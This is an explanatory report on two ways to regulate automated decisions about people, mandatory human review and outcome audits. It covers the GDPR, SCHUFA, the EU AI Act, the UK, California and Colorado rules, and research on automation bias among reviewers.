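# Human review or outcome audits: two ways to regulate automated decisions about individuals

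## What are the two kinds of rule?

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions to the staff who make them. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to check claims for benefits. Some systems learn patterns from past data, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

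A high-stakes individual decision is about one person and affects their income, liberty, health, housing, education or a similar interest. Lawmakers have two main ways to regulate such decisions when a computer takes part, and a law can require both. Under mandatory human review, the law requires a person to examine an automated output, either before the decision takes effect or afterwards on request. An outcome audit measures a system's results over many cases to look for errors or differences between groups.

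### From data to decision

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year. It collects data on each applicant, such as income, debts and past payments, and a statistical model uses the data to produce a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The software recommends approval for applicants who score above a threshold the lender has chosen and refusal for those below it. Then either the software sends out the answer automatically, or an employee reviews the recommendation and makes the final decision. The threshold is a business choice, because lowering it brings in more borrowers who default and raising it turns away more people who would have repaid.

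Suppose the model recommends 6,000 approvals and 4,000 refusals, and is wrong in 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. It approves 400 people who will default and refuses 600 who would have repaid. A real lender could count the 400 but not the 600, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this gap in the data "selective labels", meaning that the true outcome is visible only for people who were approved, released or hired.

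The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that built the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people, here the lender. One company can be both developer and deployer. The reviewer is the person who examines the model's output, and the affected person is the applicant.

It is not always clear whether a person or a tool has made a decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the tool. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it leaves out, despite contrary evidence. Rubber-stamping goes further,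 in that the reviewer approves outputs without examining the case, so the review changes nothing.

### Three forms of human review

A law can require review before the decision takes effect. The lender's staff would then have to look at all 10,000 applications, which at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this reviewer a "gate" because no decision can be issued without them. They count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine, but add that a reviewer in the right position also needs the information, ability and authority to use it.

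A law can instead require review afterwards, on request. The model's decision stands unless the applicant objects, so the reviewer is closer to what Baum and Laux call a "switch", someone who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. If 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants ask for a review, the lender has far less work. But the reviewer can review at most 200 of the 600 wrong refusals, and none of the 400 wrong approvals, because people rarely appeal against a loan they have received. This form of review depends on contestation, a person's ability to challenge a decision, give reasons and have it reconsidered.

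The third form lets applicants opt out of automated processing, which means the lender has to maintain a second process run by staff. It does not help applicants whose cases the model still handles. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints an example from Azerbaijan's 2010 law on personal data. Under that law, when someone objects to processing by information technology, the operator must get consent to another method or stop processing the data, unless the law makes the processing mandatory.

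Three rates describe how the review performs, whichever form the law takes. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output, and the override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they correct. The false-override rate is the share of right outputs that they change to wrong ones.

Suppose the lender's reviewers see every application, correct 300 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and wrongly change 180 of the 9,000 right ones. The override rate is 4.8%, the catch rate 30% and the false-override rate 2%. Wrong decisions fall from 1,000 to 880, made up of 700 missed errors and 180 new ones. If the false-override rate were 4%, reviewers would add 360 errors while removing 300, for a total of 1,060. Because there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, review reduces the total only if the catch rate is more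 than nine times the false-override rate.

The override rate alone doesn't show how often reviewers catch wrong outputs, because 480 overrides could be mostly corrections or mostly mistakes. To estimate that catch rate, the lender has to know which outputs were wrong. One way is to use seeded cases, in which a tester puts a known wrong output into a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer notices.

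### What an outcome audit measures

In an outcome audit, the lender hands over a year of records and the auditor examines the results as a whole. An audit for error compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, and here it would find the 400 defaults among the 6,000 approvals. An audit for discrimination compares results across groups. Suppose 5,000 applicants come from each of two groups, and the model approves 3,500 from the first and 2,500 from the second. The selection rates are 70% and 50%. The second group's impact ratio, its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, is 50/70, or about 0.71.

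That figure shows a gap but not its cause. The groups may differ in income, the data on one of them may be poor, or the threshold may sit where a small difference in scores has a large effect. An audit rule therefore has to state what the lender must do about a bad result, such as publish it, justify the model or change the model. The lender must also keep records of group membership, which a pure review rule would not require. Any correction comes too late for last year's applicants. Baum and Laux say that periodic inspection in general changes how a system decides in future but leaves the individual decision as it was.

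Three other checks are often called audits. An impact assessment is a forecast, usually written before launch, of whom a system might harm and what the deployer will do about it. In a document check, an inspector confirms that policies, test reports and training records exist. In a code inspection, an inspector examines the software itself, for instance to see whether race is an input. The lender could pass all three and still have an impact ratio of 0.71, because a permitted input such as a postcode can carry much of the same information as a forbidden one.

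An auditor also has to choose which results to measure. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, points out in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that many policies put a person in charge of the final decision and then test only the algorithm. Canada's directive for federal agencies, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases, along with an impact assessment and bias testing of the automated system. With Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin, Gillis built a formal model of decisions in which a person uses a machine's prediction. They found that if the person is biased, removing protected characteristics from the algorithm may not reduce disparities in the final decisions, and can even increase them. So if the lender's staff can overrule the model, the auditor needs the final decisions as well as the model's recommendations, which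 may not show what happens to applicants.

### Where the two ideas came from

The review rule began in France. In the 1970s a news report revealed that the government planned a database called SAFARI, which would link all the data it held on citizens through a single identifier. The scandal led to the data protection act of 1978. As Djeffal recounts, an early draft covered only courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private bodies. Under the final text, no administrative or private decision that assessed a person's behaviour could rest solely on an automated profile, and judges could not use such a profile even to support a decision. Legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decision-makers would use the computer to avoid responsibility, though they accepted that human decisions were fallible too. The act also let people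 question the organisation that processed their data, a right that Lanna's *France* (2026) counts among the first French standards for public algorithms.

The European Commission took up the French idea in 1990, when it proposed a similar right for the whole European Community. Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of, for example, their work performance or creditworthiness. Exceptions added during negotiations allowed such decisions where a contract or a law provided for them, with safeguards such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. The Commission had already seen a weakness in relying on people in 1992, when it warned that a machine's result looks objective and is something "to which a human decision-maker may attach too much weight".

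The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 replaced the directive. Its Article 22 keeps the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For many decisions, the near-total ban of 1978 had become a right that the affected person has to invoke.

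Outcome audits grew out of American employment law. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, even without proof of intent. The US Supreme Court accepted the theory for employment in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, replaced two differing sets of guidance with the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

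The EEOC's codified regulations (2024) set out the four-fifths guideline. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it comes from small numbers. Employers have to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and an agency may infer adverse impact if an employer has failed to keep them and a group is underrepresented in its workforce. An employer can defend a test with a low ratio by showing that it is valid for the job, but where two tests serve about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. Much of this carried over to software, and New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools requires auditors to calculate impact ratios.

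Lending had its own version, an "effects test" that regulators added in 1977 to the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the bureau holds that the act never allowed claims based on effects alone. Critics replied that discrimination would become much harder to prove just as lenders were turning to AI. Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, so the rule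 matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

The employment guidelines are also being challenged. In June 2026 the Justice Department, which had helped write them, concluded that they were unconstitutional because they pushed employers to discriminate by race to even out their numbers. Former EEOC leaders answered that Supreme Court precedent supports disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review. The dispute is over whether unequal results should create legal liability, so a regulator that rejected disparate impact could still require the lender to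 measure how often its model is wrong.

### The case for each

Supporters of review argue that people are entitled to a decision on the merits of their own case. If an applicant's income dipped because they spent a year caring for a parent, a model without that fact will treat the dip as a sign of risk, but a reviewer can ask about it. Supporters also argue that review gives people some power over the decision. While drafting the 1995 directive, the Commission wrote that a person whom institutions judge solely by their "data shadow" loses the ability to influence the decision. Review gives that person someone to address and makes someone answerable for the result.

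Supporters of audits reply that some wrongs do not show up in any single case. Each of the lender's refusals might look defensible to a careful reviewer, even though the two groups' approval rates differ by twenty percentage points. A reviewer looking at one file cannot see that gap, or learn that one output in ten is wrong. Audits can also work where the affected person cannot have a full explanation. Djeffal gives the example of German tax authorities, which keep their risk-scoring system secret so that fraudsters cannot get around it. He suggests that independent oversight may sometimes protect people better than transparency.

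Human review does little good if the reviewer defers to the machine, and the policy scholar Ben Green has argued that it can then make a flawed system seem legitimate. An audit doesn't directly help the individual. Even if the lender's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.71, the 2,500 people refused in the less-approved group still have no loan, including those who would have repaid it.

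## What does the law count as human review?

A law on human review has to define which decisions it covers and how much a person must do for their involvement to count. Several laws use one standard for both, covering only decisions that a machine makes without real human involvement. A deployer can therefore move outside these laws by adding a capable reviewer, and can claim to be outside them even if the reviewer signs off without examining the case. Other laws, including one that Colorado passed in 2026, also cover decisions that a person makes after seeing a machine's output.

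### Europe's "solely automated" threshold

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 is worded as a right, but in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, read it as a prohibition in principle. A deployer that makes such a decision therefore breaks the law even if the person never invokes the right, unless one of the exceptions applies.

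The GDPR doesn't define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, wrote in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company can't escape Article 22 by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies automated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

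The test depends on what happens inside the deployer's offices, which neither the affected person nor the regulator can easily observe. This problem came up in three cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that members of its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In practice, a company that relies on human involvement needs evidence of it.

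The other two rulings concerned decisions that drivers face every day. The court treated Uber's ride allocation and pricing as automated decisions that the company had to explain, and did the same for Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000, and Uber is appealing.

### When the score is the decision

The *SCHUFA* case dealt with another way to avoid Article 22, in which one company produces the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

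The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. On that basis, the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender, which might have to, would not have the information.

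Under the ruling, Article 22 can apply even when an employee handles the last step of the process. If the hypothetical lender bought its scores from an agency and refused nearly everyone below the threshold, the agency would be making automated decisions, even if a loan officer signed each letter. The ruling helps less when the lender builds its own model, because one company then holds both the score and the explanation. The dispute would probably return to whether the loan officer's involvement was real.

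In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The Commission put this in a separate bill from the AI Act amendment that took effect in July 2026. The new Article 22 would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. It would keep the word "solely", so it would not settle how much human involvement is enough.

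### The AI Act's duty to equip a reviewer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a different trigger, a list of high-risk uses of AI that includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits. A system with a listed use generally stays high-risk whether or not a person makes the final decision. Systems that do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only do preparatory work, are exempt unless they profile individuals. The lender's scoring model would therefore come under the act however many employees checked its output.

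Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

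These articles equip reviewers but do not generally require anyone to examine each output before it takes effect. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could warn reviewers about automation bias, and a deployer could train them, without either finding out whether they still defer to the machine, as experiments suggest many people do.

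An amendment has also postponed the duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Parliament put into statute an idea that EU law leaves to guidelines and judges. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so the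 test can change without a new act.

Parliament also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the deployer to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them human intervention if they ask. A British lender can therefore automate all of its refusals if it offers review afterwards. It has less reason than an EU lender to pretend that a person is involved, though a nominal reviewer would still let it avoid these safeguards.

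California's test is in regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses must follow these regulations from January 1, 2027. They cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this bar relatively high.

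If a business fails any part of that test, it has to give notice before using the system and explain its decisions on request. It must also let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result, with exceptions, including one for some hiring tools. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, points out that employers can exempt a tool from the rules entirely by making sure that human involvement is meaningful, but adds that this may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

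California also has a workplace law, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which was signed in September 2026 and is aimed at employers that leave discipline and dismissal to software. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with the same name, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 7 would have banned employers from relying solely on an automated system for such decisions. Where they relied "primarily" on one, it would have required a human reviewer to gather and examine other relevant information. The word "primarily" would have covered decisions in which a manager had taken some part, which the privacy regulations may leave out.

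### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado has gone furthest in defining real review by statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers a system that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the system's output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Such a system is covered even if a person makes the final decision.

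The law has large exemptions. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with this one in their insurance business. Most health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law have the main duties only as employers.

Under the act, a person may ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration after an adverse outcome. The act does not require a review before a decision takes effect. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must have enough information to understand the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

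A deployer can document most of this in advance by writing a job description or running a training course. It is harder to establish whether a reviewer defaults to the output, because the output is often correct. The hypothetical lender made 4,000 refusals, of which 600 were wrong. If the applicants who asked for review were typical, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still confirm 85% of the refusals. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. An investigator would also want to know what the reviewer read and how long they took.

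The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not explain the phrase and left the attorney general's office, the Colorado Department of Law, to clarify it. In August 2026 the office published its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which listed factors to weigh, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the cost of the review, the deployer's size, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable where someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

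Two examples in the August draft show how much the content of a review could vary. In the first, a property company uses a system to decide whether to renew leases, and the system rejects a tenant partly because of past rule violations. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the system lacked that information. The draft has the reviewer look at the tenant's evidence, because checking the software would not reveal the missing fact. In the second, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and can stop without examining the underlying evidence.

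The second example is hard to reconcile with the statutory duty to consider primary evidence. A system can work as designed and still be wrong about a person, as with the loan applicant whose income dipped while they cared for a parent. If the reviewer only confirms that the score was below the threshold, that applicant will get the same decision for the same reason.

The draft was stricter about who could do the review. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate, and the reviewer could not get help from automated decision tools. Deployers also had to record the evidence available, the time of the review and the reasons for the outcome. The office later revised and renumbered these rules.

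### Presuming that the machine mattered

A person can ask for a review only if the system materially influenced the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on how to interpret "materially influenced" and proposed two standards. Both presumed influence in certain circumstances and let the deployer rebut the presumption. The department chose the second standard. According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, that standard would make it easier for a business to argue that its tool was outside the act.

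Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026, though they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the main provisions. Colorado will presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. To rebut this presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information. It also helps to show that the decision-maker had enough time, authority and expertise, or that the decision departed from the output.

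In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at an AI score for each. Colorado presumes that the score influenced the choice because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks whichever candidate the software ranked first and considers no other information.

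When the act covers a tool, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the candidate asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist the reviewer. Staney worries that many recruiting teams could not prove that their reviews were real. Employers bought these tools so recruiters could work through candidates faster, and he thinks this speed will now count against them.

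If departures from the system's output count as evidence of human review, an employer could strengthen its record by encouraging managers to overrule the system now and then, whether or not it was wrong. This would raise the override rate, but it might also raise the false-override rate.

### Objections, omissions and the court order

Business groups argue that Colorado has set the threshold too low. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objects that "non-de minimis" is a much lower bar than California's "replace or substantially replace" and that companies will face different rules in different states. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms and banks, wanted the act to apply only where there was no meaningful human involvement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked for a test of whether the reviewer has the practical ability and authority to override the output, regardless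 of how often they do.

The Chamber's test would be easy to apply, since a policy document can show whether a reviewer has authority. But a reviewer who could override the system would pass even if they never looked closely enough to do so. The Chamber did add that the reviewer should exercise independent judgment, but the evidence it suggested (documented procedures, override functions and training) would not establish that.

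Crenshaw (2026) made a sharper objection in October in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also written for the Chamber. The draft then presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the final decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so he thought the rule would penalise accuracy and give businesses less reason to pay for human review. He also argued that the presumption ignored the half of the statutory definition that requires the output to have affected the outcome.

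Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not show influence, but nobody can observe what a reviewer would have decided without seeing the score. The law therefore needs a rule for who loses when the evidence is unclear, and only the deployer can record how its staff reached a decision. The adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the deployer reviewed the output, and leaves agreement or disagreement to the rebuttal. That answers the complaint about penalising accuracy, but a business whose staff exercise real judgment must keep records to prove it.

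Other objections concern volume. SIFMA asked in September for permission to refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card or job application denials, if the notice stated the criteria behind the denial. It also argued that using software to choose which applications staff examine should not count as material influence. But that choice can itself determine who is rejected. In one of the August draft's examples, software picks 10 of 87 job applicants for interview, and the other 77 are rejected before anyone meets them.

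Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that deployers could still use some of them to evade responsibility. In July, the groups had recommended a broader definition of covered decisions, limits on companies' right to fix violations before facing penalties, and mandatory risk assessments before deployment.

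The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required such assessments and covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the 2026 act that replaced it left out the impact assessments, the mandatory risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care.

The 2024 act, which never took effect, also required deployers to check at least once a year that a system was not causing discrimination. It gave people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature kept a form of individual review, though cost can be a reason to refuse it, and dropped the duties that would have made deployers look for patterns across cases. State discrimination law still applies to automated decisions, but people have to notice discrimination before they can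 bring a claim.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies will generally have 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Enforcement may not start on time.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also challenged the 2024 act in court. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes an April 27 order in the case, which bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies will not face penalties for alleged violations during that period.

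The order concerned the old law, but it lets xAI file its request up to 28 days after the final adoption of rules under that law or any replacement (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Staney treats enforcement of the new act as on hold too. If the November 19 adoption counts as final, xAI has until December 17 to file.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If the hypothetical lender had an employee spend ten seconds confirming each of its 4,000 yearly refusals, the checks would take about 11 hours a year. Genuinely reviewing every refusal, at ten minutes each, would take about 667 hours. If the lender instead left refusals fully automated and offered review on request, 200 ten-minute reviews would take about 33 hours, plus the work of handling notices, explanations and complaints. If the ten-second check exempted the lender from the law, it would be the option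 requiring the least work, and applicants would get neither a real review nor the rights that come with full automation.

Read properly, none of these laws lets the lender get away with this. The table sets aside exemptions for particular industries.

| Law | Does it cover the refusals? | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if the employee has no real influence | Whether the employee's review is more than symbolic |
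| *SCHUFA* ruling | Yes, for an agency that supplies the scores | Whether the lender draws strongly on the scores |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply | That the system assesses creditworthiness |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if the involvement is not meaningful | What the employee does, and how far the decision rests on profiling |
| California's privacy regulations | Yes, if the employee fails any part of the test | Whether the employee understands and analyses the output and has authority |
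| Colorado's 2026 act | Yes, by presumption | The lender must show a real review to rebut it |

The loophole is mostly a problem of evidence. A refused applicant receives the same letter whether the employee spent ten seconds or ten minutes on the file. If the lender says a person made the decision and sends no notice of automated processing, the applicant may never suspect that Article 22 or the California rules apply. The Uber drivers won their ruling only on appeal. A threshold based on meaningful involvement can still do some good because it rewards deployers for providing a real reviewer, though a deployer that gives a false account of its review gets the same reward until someone disproves it.

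*SCHUFA* and Colorado both make that false account less useful. In *SCHUFA*, the court treated the score as the decision, so what the lender's employee did afterwards mattered only if the lender did not draw strongly on the score. The duties fall on the agency, which knows how the model works and can produce such scores only under an exception to the prohibition. Colorado leaves the decision with the deployer and requires it to prove that its staff reached the decision independently. A deployer that cannot prove this may keep using the system but must explain the outcome and offer review on request. Colorado's approach also works for a lender that built its own model.

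The two approaches require different evidence as well. To show that a lender draws strongly on a score, a claimant needs to look across many applications to see how often low scores lead to refusal. Colorado's rebuttal depends on what one decision-maker read and considered in one case. The lender's logs could supply both kinds of evidence. If they showed an employee confirming 3,990 of 4,000 refusals after ten seconds on each, the lender would have trouble defending itself under either approach.

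## Do people defer to a machine's recommendation?

Laws on human review assume that a trained reviewer with enough authority will disagree with a machine when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and more recently with doctors, caseworkers and others who take advice from language models. Wrong recommendations often lead people to make mistakes, even when they could have found the right answer alone. But people also reject good advice. Courtroom evidence is more reassuring than most laboratory evidence.

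### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other available evidence contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose the hypothetical lender's model recommends refusing an applicant whose income fell while she cared for a parent, but her file contains a letter from her new employer. A loan officer who follows the recommendation without considering the letter makes a commission error. If the software also flags suspicious documents, an officer who misses a clumsy forgery because the software didn't flag it makes an omission error. The applicant can ask for a review of her refusal, but nobody will ask the lender to re-examine the forgery.

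To detect deference, researchers need cases where they know the machine is wrong, such as seeded ones. A comparison group that works without the machine also helps, because some people would have made the same mistakes anyway.

### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment that became a starting point for later work. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half had only the instruments.

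The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse at monitoring than those who did not. They missed events that the computer did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice when the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

*Automation*, an account of a closely related study, compared people with and without an aid on the same events, which let the researchers attribute the omission errors to the aid and not to general carelessness. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked properly. Whether such an aid does more good than harm therefore depends partly on how often it fails.

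Students in a simulator have little at stake, but professional pilots also made both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern computerised aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often remembered seeing expected cues that had not been there. If loan officers do the same, the reasons they write down after a decision may be honest but a poor record of what they checked.

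### Why people follow the machine

One proposed cause of deference is that people learn to trust a system that is usually right. The hypothetical lender's model is right nine times out of ten, so an officer who spends ten minutes checking each output works an average of 100 minutes for every wrong one they come across. If the model were right 99 times out of 100, that would rise to 1,000 minutes. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

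People also save effort by agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

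Divided attention is a third explanation. In a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that people who rely on a machine turn their attention to other tasks, or look at contrary evidence without taking it in. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account as a problem of how people allocate attention. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews studies finding that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance. On this account, too many files could make a conscientious officer as prone to automation bias as a lazy officer with a light caseload.

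*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that people may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. If a borrower defaults, a loan officer who followed the model's recommendation can blame the model, while one who overruled it is responsible for the mistake.

The evidence on blame is mixed, partly because accountability can lead people either to check a machine's recommendation or to accept it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and show less automation bias. But in the study of pilots, telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Staff have a reason to check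 if their employer holds them accountable for accuracy, but a reason to agree with the machine if they have to justify only their overrides.

### Does experience protect people?

Experienced people might be less likely to follow a wrong recommendation because they can work out the answer themselves. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

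*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this mammogram study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

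Those figures probably overstate the harm. They compare radiologists' scores after wrong suggestions with their scores after right ones, and the right suggestions may have helped them score higher than they would have alone. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so the error rates can't be applied directly to a hospital.

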